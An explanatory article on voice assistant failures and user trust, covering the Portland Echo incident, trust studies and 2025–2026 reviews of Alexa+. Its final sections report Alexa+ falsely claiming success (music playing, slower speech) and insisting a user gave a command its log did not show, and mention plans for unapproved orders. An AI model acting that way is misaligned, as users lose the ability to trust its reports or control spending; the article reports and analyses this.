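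A San Diego morning show then covered the story, and its anchor, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a ..." Viewers complained to the station that their own Echos had responded. The Register and Gizmodo wrote that the devices had tried to order dollhouses. Fortune (2017), citing the station, wrote that they had placed orders, and mentioned "a handful" of people who reported the problem. The AI Incident Database refers to "numerous orders", and *Amazon's Alexa Accidentally Orders a Bunch of Dollhouses* (2017), on the website of the radio presenter Howard Stern, says that dollhouses arrived on viewers' doorsteps.

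Snopes looked for a viewer who had received a dollhouse and found nobody. A source told Adweek that there had been no surge in orders. Most likely, Patton's remark activated some Echos, a few of them asked whether to order a dollhouse, and nobody said "yes". If so, the confirmation question kept several false activations from becoming orders.

### The Portland message

The question did not help a couple in Portland, Oregon, in May 2018. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 broke the story after interviewing the wife, who gave only her first name, Danielle. The couple had Echos in every room to control the heating, lights and security system. One of her husband's employees called from Seattle and told them to unplug the devices because he had received a recording of their conversation. The husband did not believe him until he mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

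Amazon investigated and described the following sequence:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up. As the letter to the senators explains, Amazon's servers check the wake word a second time with more powerful software, so that check must have failed too.
2. Alexa took the next part of the conversation for a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched something the couple said to a name in their contacts.
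4. It said the name, asked "right?", and took more of the conversation for the answer "right".
5. It sent the recording to the employee.

Alexa's speech recognition failed at every step that depended on it, but the only remaining step, delivery, worked correctly, so the message service sent the message as instructed.

Danielle disputes part of this account. She told KIRO 7 that the device gave no audible warning. In a later interview, she added that the Echo had been right next to her with its volume at seven out of ten, according to *Alexa, no! Amazon explains how an echo shared a couple's private conversation*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Nigeria. Amazon has maintained that Alexa asked both questions aloud. Danielle acknowledged that Amazon's engineers had looked at the logs, but a log of what Alexa said does not establish that anyone could hear it over a conversation.

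It is also unclear how often Alexa asked such questions. Amazon told the senators that Alexa asks for confirmation before important actions, such as sending a message. According to CNN's account in LEX 18's *How An Alexa Speaker Recorded, Shared A Private Conversation* (2018), the Echo confirmed a contact's name only when the address book held several similar names. If CNN was right, Alexa sent many messages without confirming the contact's name.

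If Amazon's account is correct, Alexa asked for explicit confirmation, but the check failed because the answer came through the same microphone and recogniser as the command. A confirmation is supposed to add a second piece of evidence, but here both the command and the answer came from two people talking near a device that had begun to listen by mistake. The couple could not correct Alexa because they did not know they were in a conversation with it. In the rule for when to ask, *d*, the share of errors that the check catches, was therefore zero.

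The shared cause also makes such accidents more likely than they seem. Suppose that each of the four mishearings had a one in 100 chance. If they were independent, all four would happen once in 100 million attempts. But after the first, the people in the room are still talking, and the device is now listening for a name or a "right". If each of the three later mistakes had a one in ten chance, the sequence would happen once in 100,000 attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, but customers spoke to Alexa billions of times a month, so even very rare sequences were bound to occur.

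Amazon knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message, but that count leaves out failures that users never discovered. Danielle discovered this one because the recipient called. If the recipient had just deleted the puzzling recording, she would not have known to complain. In at least one earlier case, a man in North Carolina said in 2017 that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*.

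Several changes could have helped. The technology site Six Colors (2018) proposed that the Echo ask its questions at an audible level whatever the volume setting, although according to Danielle the volume was not the problem. The Echo already had a light ring that glowed blue while it was sending audio, and an optional tone, but these help only if someone notices them and knows what they mean. Amazon had just dealt with a similar fault by changing a command. In March 2018, after Alexa had startled people by laughing for no apparent reason, the company replaced "Alexa, laugh" with the longer "Alexa, can you laugh?", which Alexa is less likely to hear by mistake.

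The surest remedy is to require a confirmation that background talk cannot supply, such as a tap on a phone or the press of a button on the speaker. A spoken code would also have worked, because people often say "right" but almost never recite a particular string of digits. Amazon already offered such a code for purchases, most of which customers could cancel or return. In its letter, the company did not mention a code for messages, which cannot be taken back once the recipient has played them.

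Amazon offered to disable messaging on Danielle's account so she could keep using the Echos to control her home. By then she had unplugged all of them and was asking for a refund. "I'm never plugging that device in again," she told KIRO 7, "because I can't trust it." She no longer wanted Alexa to run the heating and lights either, though they had nothing to do with the mistake.

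## How trust after a failure depends on the task: a 2023 study and later surveys

Danielle lost trust in her Echos altogether, but most people seem to react more narrowly. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) found that users often stop using the assistant for the task that went wrong, keep using it for other tasks, and return to the failed task later.

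The researchers all worked at Google, one as an intern, and Google makes one of the assistants involved. They collected 199 descriptions of failures from 107 people and interviewed 12 users. They then asked 268 other people to read about 12 failures and rate how much they would trust the assistant after each one.

### Twelve sources of failure

The contributors described what they had said to the assistant, how it had responded and what was happening around them. The researchers sorted these accounts into twelve sources of failure, grouped into four types. Attention failures concern whether the assistant starts listening at the right time, and perception failures concern whether it captures the words. Understanding failures concern whether it grasps what the user meant, and response failures concern what it then says or does. The scheme derives from the four uncertainties that Paek and Horvitz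 distinguished in 2000.

In the survey, each person read one description for each source, drawn at random from five. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the assistant was "generally capable of accurately responding to commands".

| Source of failure | Type | One of the collected examples | Mean confidence in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Understanding | Someone asks how old the fighter Johnny Walker is and hears when the whisky company began | 62.6 |
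| Spurious trigger (a false activation) | Attention | The assistant answers a question meant for a colleague called Sherry | 57.9 |
| Delayed trigger | Attention | A driver has to ask for a route again before the assistant responds | 49.3 |
| Noisy channel | Perception | Children and a barking dog drown out a question about the weather | 49.2 |
| Truncation | Perception | The assistant multiplies the first three of four numbers | 48.7 |
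| No understanding | Understanding | The assistant rejects a command that worked before | 45.3 |
| Incorrect action | Response | The assistant gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant | 44.0 |
| No action | Response | The assistant's light spins and goes out, with no answer | 43.2 |
| Misunderstanding | Understanding | Someone asks for the theme from *Halloween* and gets scary sounds | 42.4 |
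| Transcription | Perception | Someone asks about Murrieta, California, and hears the temperature in Marietta, Georgia | 42.3 |
| Missed trigger | Attention | Someone asks for a timer and gets no response | 41.2 |
| Overcapture | Perception | The assistant keeps listening until the user gives up and turns off the lights by hand | 38.5 |

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that compares each source with incorrect action on a logarithmic scale. The coefficients are 0.46 for ambiguity, 0.36 for false activations and −0.13 for overcapture. (The paper's text gives −0.10 for overcapture, but in its results table that is the figure for missed triggers.) Transcription, misunderstanding, no understanding and no action did not differ reliably from incorrect action.

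Baughan and colleagues suggest that people mind a failure most when it wastes their time and least when they can see why it happened. This explanation fits the failures at the top and bottom of the table better than those in the middle. A late response also wastes time, yet it left confidence at 49.3. They count mishearing among the failures people can understand, but transcription errors came third from the bottom. A simpler explanation may be that people took the question literally. An assistant that gives the correct founding date of a whisky company has responded accurately to a command, though not the intended one, and an assistant that interrupts a conference call was not given a command.

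False activations might damage trust much more if their consequences were more serious. The one in the table only interrupted a call, whereas the one in Portland sent a private conversation to an employee. The survey compared sources of failure without varying the stakes, so it can't show how much the loss of trust depends on a failure's consequences.

The paper uses "incorrect action" to mean giving incorrect information, not an error such as messaging the wrong person. A wrong answer scored about the same as no answer on ability, but on whether the assistant would avoid harming its users, the wrong answer scored 53.6, the lowest of the twelve. The person who asked about the restaurant was told that it was open until 1 a.m., drove there and found that it had closed at 11:30 p.m. This is close to a silent failure, because nothing in the reply suggested a problem.

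The survey respondents, however, learned of each mistake by reading a short description of it. The survey did not test situations in which an assistant falsely reports success and nothing alerts the user to the mistake.

The multiplication example shows how a reply can expose a mistake. Asked to multiply 54, 39, 33 and 22, the assistant answered, "54 times 39 times 33 is 69,498." Repeating the numbers implicitly confirmed what it had heard, which gave the user a chance to notice that 22 was missing. If the assistant had said only "69,498", few people would have known the answer was wrong.

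### Playing a song, texting a coworker and transferring money

After each failure, people also rated how much they trusted the assistant with three tasks, from 1 ("I do not trust it at all") to 5 ("I completely trust it"). The averages were 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a coworker and 1.56 for transferring money. For the last average to be that low, at least 44% of the ratings for transferring money must have been 1.

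The researchers had chosen these tasks after a trial with 88 people, who also rated weather forecasts and editing a shopping list. Trust in the forecast was about the same as trust in music, which makes sense if people go by stakes. But the shopping list did no better than the text to a coworker, although a wrong item on a list is easy to delete. (The paper also calls the list a "shopping cart", which would be riskier.)

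The telephone systems' rule for when to ask gives one reason why a single failure can matter much more for money than for music. Suppose the failure leads someone to think that 5% of requests go wrong, when they had assumed 1%. With the same illustrative losses per error as before, the expected loss per request rises by 0.4 seconds for a song, 24 seconds for an email and 288 seconds for a bank transfer. Someone could therefore reasonably keep asking for music by voice while refusing to move money that way.

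The survey can't show that the failures caused the gap, because it had no condition without a failure. People might have rated money transfers at 1.56 before they read about any failure. The paper also averages the task ratings over all twelve failures, so it doesn't show whether trust in payments falls further than trust in music. The averages show how regular users rank the three tasks when they have a failure in mind.

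Confidence in the assistant's ability was the best predictor of trust in all three tasks, with a coefficient of 0.048 for the song, 0.064 for the text and 0.076 for the transfer. The other two predictors were benevolence, meaning that the assistant is designed to satisfy its users' commands, and integrity, meaning that it will not harm them. The paper's text puts benevolence second for every task, but its table shows integrity ahead for the transfer, at 0.030 against 0.017. When money is involved, people seem to care more about whether the assistant could harm them than about whether it is designed to do what they ask. The same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, so the coefficients don't show that confidence in ability causes trust in the task.

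None of the questions mentioned a chance to check the details. Someone who answered 1 for transfers may have meant "never" or "only if I can see the amount first". The low score for money is therefore equally consistent with wanting to check the amount on a screen and with not wanting to use a voice assistant for money at all.

The survey has several other limits. People imagined the failures instead of experiencing them, and they were regular users, who probably forgive more than others do. Memory may also have shaped the interviews. None of the 12 interviewees mentioned a missed trigger, although it was the second most common failure in the collection and one of the most damaging in the survey.

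### Giving up a task and going back to it

One interviewee used to answer text messages by voice while baking, when having cookie dough on their hands made speaking most useful and checking the phone hardest. They would say "Reply" and dictate the message, "and nothing would get sent", so they had to stop, go back to the phone and type.

The same person described what they did after the assistant picked the wrong name from their contacts. The next couple of times, they opened the contact list and pressed the button themselves. Then, walking to the car with keys in one hand, they would try speaking again. They called this building the trust back up, but the convenience of speaking with one hand occupied may have mattered as much as trust. People can return to relying on a tool because it is convenient, which is one reason Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust.

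Other interviewees distinguished between tasks within a category such as music or shopping. After the assistant found the wrong sweater, one searched for clothes by hand but still asked it to look for groceries. Another spelled out "G-E-C-S" to get songs by the duo 100 gecs and kept using the assistant for music, but stayed wary of certain musicians' names. This trust is well calibrated, since unusual names are harder to recognise. The same problem would affect an unusual name in the address book, so a careful user would be wary there too.

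Baughan and colleagues emphasise that people rebuild trust through simple tasks such as playing music. Asking for a song is a low-risk way to check whether the assistant recognises and interprets speech correctly. It doesn't show whether a message will reach the right contact or a bank will carry out a payment, so trust earned with music should transfer only partly to those tasks.

Earlier users seem to have gone back to abandoned tasks less often. For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users, mostly British and mostly using Siri, between November 2014 and February 2015. Both worked at Microsoft, which had its own assistant, Cortana. After an important task had failed a few times, usually between two and six, people formed a settled opinion of the assistant and kept to basic tasks such as reminders. One man gave up after trying several times to get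 Siri to book cinema tickets.

Better technology may explain some of the difference between the two studies. In the earlier one, all but one of the women said the assistant could not reliably recognise their voice. Baughan's interviewees also included eight daily users, and anyone who had stopped using assistants permanently would not have qualified. With 12 interviews in one study and 14 in the other, it would be unwise to conclude that users in general have become more forgiving.

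Luger and Sellen provide some of the most direct evidence that people want to check an assistant's work on a screen. All 14 participants said they wanted to see that the assistant had carried out complex tasks accurately. Even the two who called themselves serious users would not send a message without looking at it first. Many would not let the assistant make phone calls because it might call the wrong person, and one man imagined having to talk to someone he had not spoken to in seven or eight years.

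They did not want to check everything, though. After an assistant had set alarms correctly many times, they accepted its spoken confirmation without checking a screen, unless the alarm was important. One of the serious users thought Siri could handle a request that allowed some error, but not an email in which the wording mattered.

These interviews are limited evidence about voice-only assistants, because nearly everyone was using a phone and had a screen at hand. But people mainly spoke to their assistants while cycling, driving or looking after children, and all of them counted it as a failure when the assistant responded to a request by showing web search results. They couldn't easily check an email before sending it in those situations, so they usually didn't delegate it.

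### Self-correction and apologies

An assistant might keep some of its users' trust by detecting and correcting a mistake. Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021), in *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, tested this with 101 students and an Amazon Echo Dot running scripts that the researchers had written. Each student imagined they were about to drive to a friend's house and asked the device to give directions, send a text message, set a reminder and play relaxing music.

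Alexa got everything right for some students and everything wrong for others. When it failed, it looked up a business school instead of the friend's house, addressed the text to Denice Cassaro instead of Denice Johnson, set a reminder about tickets to Venice instead of tickets with Denice, and played heavy metal. In half the conditions, Alexa then paused and said something like "It seems I made a mistake, what's up?" The researchers had told the students to imagine that Alexa could see their reactions through a camera, but it spoke at scripted times.

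The researchers combined ratings of how successful, efficient and frustrated the students felt into one score. Students whose Alexa corrected its mistakes scored 2.30 standard deviations higher than those whose Alexa left them uncorrected, but 1.44 lower than those whose Alexa made no mistakes. An unnecessary offer to correct something lowered the score by 0.89 and made Alexa seem anxious.

Horvitz's threshold gives a rough guide to when Alexa should ask whether it has made a mistake. The potential loss from asking is 0.89 and the potential gain is 2.30, so Alexa should ask when it estimates the chance of a mistake at above 0.89 / (0.89 + 2.30), or about 28%. These figures measure only how successful the students felt. If the mistake were a payment to the wrong person, asking would be worthwhile at a much lower probability.

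The benefit of self-correction is probably smaller than 2.30 suggests, because the scripts differed in other ways. The Alexa that did not correct itself announced that it would text the wrong Denice and answered every objection with "Sorry, I didn't get that". The one that corrected itself asked before sending. The comparison therefore also includes the effects of asking for confirmation and of ignoring the user. The experiment also did not measure whether students would trust Alexa with a more important task afterwards.

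Nine of the 30 students in the group without corrections said afterwards that Alexa had tried to repair its mistakes. They may have counted "Sorry, I didn't get that" as an attempt. If so, an apology can make people think an assistant is dealing with a problem when it isn't.

Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, compared ways of apologising. In an online simulation, 37 people ordered items by voice from five assistants, each of which confused two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow. Every assistant found the right item on its second attempt. One said nothing about the mistake. The other four apologised, either seriously or casually, and either took the blame or blamed the engineers.

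People liked the assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame more than the one that did not apologise, rating them 4.26 and 3.81 on a five-point scale. But the researchers found no reliable difference in people's willingness to use those two for shopping. Willingness differed clearly only between the assistant that did not apologise, at 3.81, and the one that apologised seriously but blamed its engineers, at 3.24.

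This seems sensible, because an apology does not show that the next order will be right, particularly if the assistant apologises after every error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) observes that chatbots now routinely do this. An explanation can be more useful. If an assistant says that it has trouble with words that sound alike, the user knows which orders to check.

Both experiments also depended on someone or something detecting the mistake. An assistant that has wrongly recorded an email as sent can't correct the error or apologise for it until the error is detected.

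### Four weeks with Alexa at home

Recordings made in people's homes give a better idea of how often an assistant detects its own mistakes. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Echo Dots for four weeks in 15 homes, mostly those of people in their seventies and eighties. A recorder started when the speaker's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went out, so it also captured what people said after Alexa had finished.

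Of the 2,552 exchanges, 632 (about a quarter) contained an error, and the rate stayed between 20% and 30% throughout the four weeks. Participants showed they had noticed about 80% of the errors by reacting aloud or trying again. The other 20% are not all silent failures, since someone can notice an error and say nothing.

Alexa began a repair after only 29 of the 632 errors, or less than 5%. In 57 cases, it captured the request correctly but gave no response. Participants made no remark about any of these failures, but they reacted aloud to 40% of false activations. An assistant that looked for signs of annoyance, as Alexa supposedly did in the laboratory, would have found none when it failed to respond. It could still have learned something from repeated requests, which were participants' most common way of dealing with errors.

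People in the 2023 survey trusted voice assistants more with a song than with a message, although communication requests succeeded 70 times out of 71 and music requests only about 80% of the time. So experience of failure can't be the main reason for the difference in trust. The stakes explain it better, since someone who hears the wrong song can ask for another.

Reminders were among the least reliable of the common tasks. The failure rate for the 251 requests was 35% according to the paper's text and 51% according to its table. Most of the failures described in the text occurred when someone tried to stop a reminder that was already sounding. One woman told Alexa that she had taken her medicine, and it replied that it did not know that. She knew about the failure, but it was a nuisance because she had to try three more times before the reminder stopped.

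The recordings show less about what happened after Alexa replied. If Alexa confirmed a reminder but never gave it, or confirmed a message that never arrived, the exchange could be counted as a success. The 70 successes out of 71 may therefore include some undetected failures.

At the end of the study, participants could keep the speaker or take $50, and 12 of the 15 homes kept it. They had already learned that about one request in four would go wrong. Their choice is evidence that people will accept a high error rate in an assistant they use mainly for music, questions, reminders and the weather, but not that they would accept a similar rate for payments.

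### Surveys of what people would hand over

Consumer surveys cover more people than these studies but usually reveal less about their reasons. Speech Technology's *With Voice, Consumers Struggle to Balance Convenience with Trust*, an undated article in a trade magazine, describes a survey by PYMNTS, a publisher that covers the payments industry. It reports how many consumers were comfortable using voice for different tasks:

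| Task | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Playing music | 38% |
| Asking for directions | 36% |
| Setting alarms and reminders | 35% |
| Turning on lights | 34% |
| Paying for purchases | 21% |
| Scheduling a doctor's appointment | 13% |
| Opening a bank account | 11% |
| Applying for a mortgage or other loan | 9% |

The order broadly follows the stakes, but stakes don't explain all of it. Playing the wrong song does little harm, so the 62% who did not choose music probably had other reasons, such as preferring their phone. More people were comfortable paying by voice than booking a doctor's appointment, although an appointment is usually easy to cancel. Finding a time that suits both sides takes several exchanges, and some people may not want to discuss their health with a speaker.

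The article does not give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the question, and wording can change the results a lot. In PwC's 2018 survey, half of the American users said they had bought something by voice, far more than the 21% in this survey who were comfortable paying that way. PYMNTS also has an interest in the subject, and its conclusion that businesses that invest in voice at the right time will be well placed to succeed favors companies that sell voice technology.

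According to the article, people held back from the more complex tasks because they worried about data errors and security breaches. Checking a screen helps only with the errors. Someone who sees $500 instead of $50 can stop the payment, but they can't tell from a correct amount whether the account is safe from thieves. The percentages don't show how many of the people who rejected voice payments would accept them with a screen.

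PYMNTS has since written about AI agents in general, which people may use by typing as well as by speaking. In *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, published on 2 December 2026, Webster (2026) concludes that consumers hand over control of shopping, paying and booking to an agent "one key at a time", and that experience with AI and pressure predict who will be ready first. Baughan's interviewees similarly extended their trust task by task. But willingness to use agents is weak evidence of willingness to use them by voice alone, because someone who asks an agent on a laptop to book a flight can read the date and price before paying.

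## Alexa+ in 2025 and 2026: new powers and less predictable routine tasks

Echo owners may soon be able to book flights, hotels, trains and car hire through Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon rebuilt on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In October 2026, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that the travel company eDreams ODIGEO would offer these bookings within weeks. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and at first gave it only to early testers. It opened Alexa+ to anyone with an Echo in December, according to *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025). Several reviewers found Alexa+ worse than the old Alexa at setting timers and turning on lights.

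### How Amazon rebuilt Alexa

Programmers wrote a separate procedure for each thing the old Alexa could do, as Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times for *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). A request for a ten-minute timer matched the timer command, which had a blank for the length of time. Alexa often misheard people, but when it heard them correctly, the same words normally led to the same action. When a request matched no command, Alexa said it couldn't help.

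A language model generates its output piece by piece, using probabilities learned in training. In an assistant, that output can be an instruction for a lamp or a booking service, so the model can handle sentences that no programmer foresaw. In one of Amazon's examples, someone says "I'm chilly" and Alexa+ turns up the thermostat. But the same request may produce different instructions on different days, because the choice is partly random and also depends on the earlier conversation. A wrong instruction can also be a valid one. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) ("I tested Alexa+ and, exasperated, switched it off again after a week"), Martin Thalberg reports that he named a lamp and a brightness, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating.

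Amazon acknowledged at the launch that language models "can be unpredictable", which may be acceptable in a chat but not when they control devices in someone's home. An employee quoted in Kowatek's *Amazon must solve hallucination problem before launching AI-enabled Alexa*, a repost of a Financial Times report, said the difficulty was getting Alexa to work "close to 100 percent of the time".

When a task has several steps, each step needs to be even more reliable. Amazon designed Alexa+ to make a series of calls to other companies' software, for example to book a table and then text a friend about it. If a task has five steps and each goes right 98% of the time, the task succeeds only about 90% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

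Amazon responded by combining the two kinds of system. Alexa+ sends each request to whichever of more than 70 models suits it best. It carries out actions through what Amazon calls "experts", which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as groups of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions. If a company has no suitable API, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would. Rausch told Roose that the aim was to connect the new ways of speaking to "predictable outcomes or behaviors".

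This should help when the model has understood the request, because conventional software can then carry it out, but it can't help much when the model has chosen the wrong action. If Alexa+ mistakes a request about a lamp for one about the heating, the software will turn on the heating as instructed.

Amazon could still catch some errors by applying rules more strictly. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue describes asking Alexa+ for a plumber. It asked how soon he needed one and displayed four possible answers, including "ASAP". When he said "ASAP", it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." Pogue points out that it could have listened for only those four answers.

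Rausch said that the models also respond slowly when they have to follow many instructions, so Amazon can't simply add a rule for every mistake. In an early demonstration inside Amazon, Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song.

Amazon also changed what happens when Alexa can't do something. Brian Heater, who interviewed Rausch for Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), suggested that the old Alexa's refusals had been frustrating but had also served as a safety net. Rausch replied that Amazon had adopted the principle of "no dead ends", meaning that Alexa+ should at least be able to discuss a capability it lacks and explain how to get the job done. That helps if the explanation is correct, but an assistant that always gives an answer must be very good at detecting what it can't do. Both Thalberg and *Alexa+, the Liar?*, Bernhard Rotter's June 2026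 review for Notebookcheck, suggest that the old refusal was sometimes better.

### Bookings, purchases and the checks that Amazon describes

Alexa+ can reserve a table through OpenTable, order an Uber, order meals through Grubhub or Uber Eats, buy from Amazon, and write and send emails. In May 2026, Amazon renamed Rufus, the assistant in its shopping app and on its website, to Alexa for Shopping. On 29 October, Amazon announced that this assistant could handle more than 100 tasks, including changes to subscriptions.

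The table draws on Amazon's list of Alexa+ features, its help page *Shopping with Alexa+*, and its October announcement. A dash means that none of the three describes a check or a remedy for that action.

| Action | How the user can check it | How the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | — | — |
| Book a restaurant table | — | — |
| Order an Uber | Ride options and fares appear on the screen | — |
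| Order a meal | Changes to the order appear on the screen | — |
| Buy from Amazon by voice | — | Say "Cancel my order" |
| Buy automatically at a target price | The user sets the target in advance | — |
| Restock household goods on a schedule | The user reviews the cart and checks out | Remove the item before checkout |
| Change a subscription | — | Ask for another change |
| Buy from another shop through Amazon | The user taps a "Buy For Me" button | — |

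Alexa+ may still ask for confirmation where the table shows a dash. When Pogue ordered an Uber by voice, he chose the type of car and then confirmed the trip. The old Alexa asked for a spoken "yes" before a purchase, and Alexa+ may well do the same. But Amazon advertises that people can write and send email entirely by voice, and it doesn't explain how they would notice a wrong recipient. Sending an email is also one of the hardest actions in the table to undo.

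The new powers over refunds and subscriptions are more modest than they may sound. Alexa for Shopping can tell customers where their refund is, but Amazon does not claim it can grant one. People reach these features through the app or the desktop website (Sood, 2026, *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*), so they have a screen in front of them.

Automatic purchases depart furthest from the idea that people check the details before they pay. A customer can ask Alexa for Shopping to buy a T-shirt when it costs $15 or less. Amazon then checks the price regularly and charges the customer's default payment method when the price reaches the target. The purchase may come weeks after the customer approved the rule, when they may have already found a T-shirt elsewhere. A $15 target at least limits the cost, but Amazon also accepts targets such as "30%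 off", which don't specify an amount.

Customers can choose an alert instead. In an example from Amazon's May announcement, a customer asks for a price alert on a laptop. A few days later their Echo reports that the price has fallen, and the customer immediately tells it to buy the laptop. This fits the evidence from the older Echo, which suggested that people need a screen mainly to choose between products. By the time the Echo speaks, the customer has chosen the laptop and knows the price. The example is an advertisement, though, and doesn't show that anyone shops this way.

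Amazon may go further and let Alexa place orders that the customer has neither requested nor approved. Panos Panay, who heads its devices division, told an audience in December 2025 that if someone orders the same groceries often enough, Alexa "can just order ahead of time". This might be convenient for detergent, since an unwanted bottle is a small loss. At present, the scheduled restocking that Amazon describes only fills the cart or sends a notification, and the customer still has to check out.

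### What reviewers found

The four most detailed reviews each cover a single household. All four reviewers used an Echo Show, which has a screen, so their reviews reveal little about how Alexa+ performs by voice alone. When Pogue asked the price of a MacBook Neo, Alexa+ said it started at $639 while the screen showed one for $696. When he objected, Alexa+ agreed that the first result cost $696. Someone with only a speaker would have heard the lower price and had no reason to question it.

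Checking a screen would not have exposed every error. Roose asked Alexa+ to find the box grater that the review site Wirecutter recommended and add it to his Amazon cart. Alexa+ named the OXO Good Grips, but Wirecutter's choice was a Cuisipro. Roose caught the mistake before ordering. Comparing only the spoken name with the product in the cart might not have revealed it, because the two could have matched even though Alexa+ was wrong about Wirecutter's choice.

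Pogue's review is the only one with a count. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got "about half" right. He mentions a delivery on July 6 and a new Siri due in the autumn, so the test took place in the summer of 2026. Pogue filmed the session but doesn't explain what counted as correct, or whether Alexa+ could pass a task on its second attempt. He took many of the tasks from Amazon's own list of things to try, so the test probably included more unusual requests than an ordinary day would. Alexa+ also treated his Spotify account as a free one at first, and this one fault spoiled several music requests. The result is a fair test of Amazon's advertising in one home, but it doesn't show that half of all requests to Alexa+ fail.

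Some advertised features were not yet available. Amazon promised in its launch article that Alexa+ could text a friend about a restaurant booking. More than a year later, Pogue found that it could not send texts and learned that the feature was coming soon.

Bookings often went well. Del Rey (2025) used Alexa+ for a few weeks and reported in Fortune, in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, that ordering an Uber by voice worked seamlessly. When he asked for a table at a sushi restaurant that did not use OpenTable, Alexa+ told him it couldn't book one and offered the phone number. He was disappointed, but he knew he had no reservation. Finding cheap football tickets worked, though it took four minutes of talking, and he wondered whether using a phone would have been quicker.

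Dan Wroclawski had more mixed results with bookings but liked the assistant better overall. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, written in late 2025 after he had used Alexa+ since October, he reports booking an Italian restaurant without trouble. But when he asked for an Uber, Alexa+ got both his home address and the destination wrong. It evidently had the correct home address stored, because it gave that address when he asked for it separately.

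Wroclawski's family found the new version much easier to talk to. The old Alexa regularly failed to understand his five-year-old son, while Alexa+ handled the boy's pauses and repeated words. When Wroclawski remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. When he asked it to switch on the garden lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, it set up a routine that worked. He then stopped moving his smart home away from Alexa.

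For other people, routine tasks got worse. Roose had cancelled alarms with the old Alexa hundreds of times without a problem, but Alexa+ did not respond when he tried. Thalberg found that Alexa+ took too long to switch on a light and confused rooms, groups and devices. Some Amazon employees had similar complaints. Business Insider's *Alexa 'killed my fish'*, published in late December 2025, drew on messages from an internal channel for people testing unreleased features. The channel had more than 6,400 members in October, and dozens wrote that routine tasks had begun to fail. One could not get Alexa+ to play the right song, and another's device started playing music at 3 a.m.

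An Amazon spokesperson responded that these employees had used a different version from the one available to the public. That is a reasonable objection to using their messages as evidence about customers. The channel was also meant for collecting problems, so the messages are poor evidence of how many testers were satisfied.

### Songs that did not play and a lamp that nobody asked for

In several of these failures, Alexa+ falsely reported success. It told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. He checked another Echo downstairs, but the music wasn't playing there either. He also asked Alexa+ to speak more slowly so that he could take notes. It said it had changed its speed, and then spoke even faster.

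Pogue asked Alexa+ for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck, and it played Wes Montgomery. When he objected, it said it was now playing the real "Take Five" but played Gerry Mulligan. On the third attempt, it announced the right song and then played nothing for 23 seconds. When Pogue asked whether it had crashed, it said the song should be playing. In another test, Alexa+ said it had created a playlist of opening numbers from Broadway shows, but it began with the finale of *Company*. Pogue later learned that Alexa+ could make playlists only on Amazon Music, and he was using Spotify, so the old Alexa's "I can't do that" would have been more useful.

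In all these cases the user noticed within seconds, because they heard silence or the wrong song. Alexa+ may make false claims about other tasks just as often, but reviewers can report only the failures they discover, and someone who is told that an email has gone out may not find out for days that it hasn't.

Rotter's timer failed less obviously. He set it while cooking, with his parents talking nearby, and Alexa+ confirmed it. A few minutes later, Alexa+ said something that nobody took in over the conversation, and he then discovered that the timer was gone. Rotter blames Follow-Up Mode, which was on by default. It makes Alexa+ listen for a few seconds after each answer so that people can continue without the wake word. But if the timer vanished minutes after the confirmation, that window should already have closed. The speaker may have mistaken another word for "Alexa". Either way, talk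 in the room probably acted as a command, as it had in Portland.

The word "liar" in Rotter's title refers to a different incident. Alexa+ told him that Lake Neufeld in Austria was only a few metres deep, when its depth is 24 metres. He noticed the error only because he knew that people dive there. He could not reproduce it in the app's chat function, which gave the correct answer every time. Rotter suspects that Alexa+ had confused the lake with the much shallower Lake Neusiedl, which would make the answer a mistake rather than a lie. The answer's confident tone bothered him.

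TechRadar's *‘Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing’*, from early 2026, retells the most disputed case, in which a Reddit user's lamp came on without a request. When the user complained, Alexa+ insisted that they had given the command and suggested that they had a selective memory. The user then asked it to play back the request, and it replied that its activity log showed no voice commands from the last few minutes.

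It isn't clear why the lamp came on. A forgotten routine or someone else's phone could have turned it on, and neither would have left a voice command in the log. If Alexa+ described the log correctly, a false activation is less likely, because it should have been logged. The clearest fault came afterwards, when Alexa+ said the user had made a request it had no record of. Other people on Reddit described similar experiences, but their replies can't show how common the problem is.

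The easiest way to check for a silent failure is to ask the assistant what it has done. But its answer comes from the same kind of system that may have made the mistake, so users need a record that the model did not write. Alexa+ keeps a history of conversations in its app, but when Pogue asked how to find the history of his commands, it directed him to buttons that did not exist.

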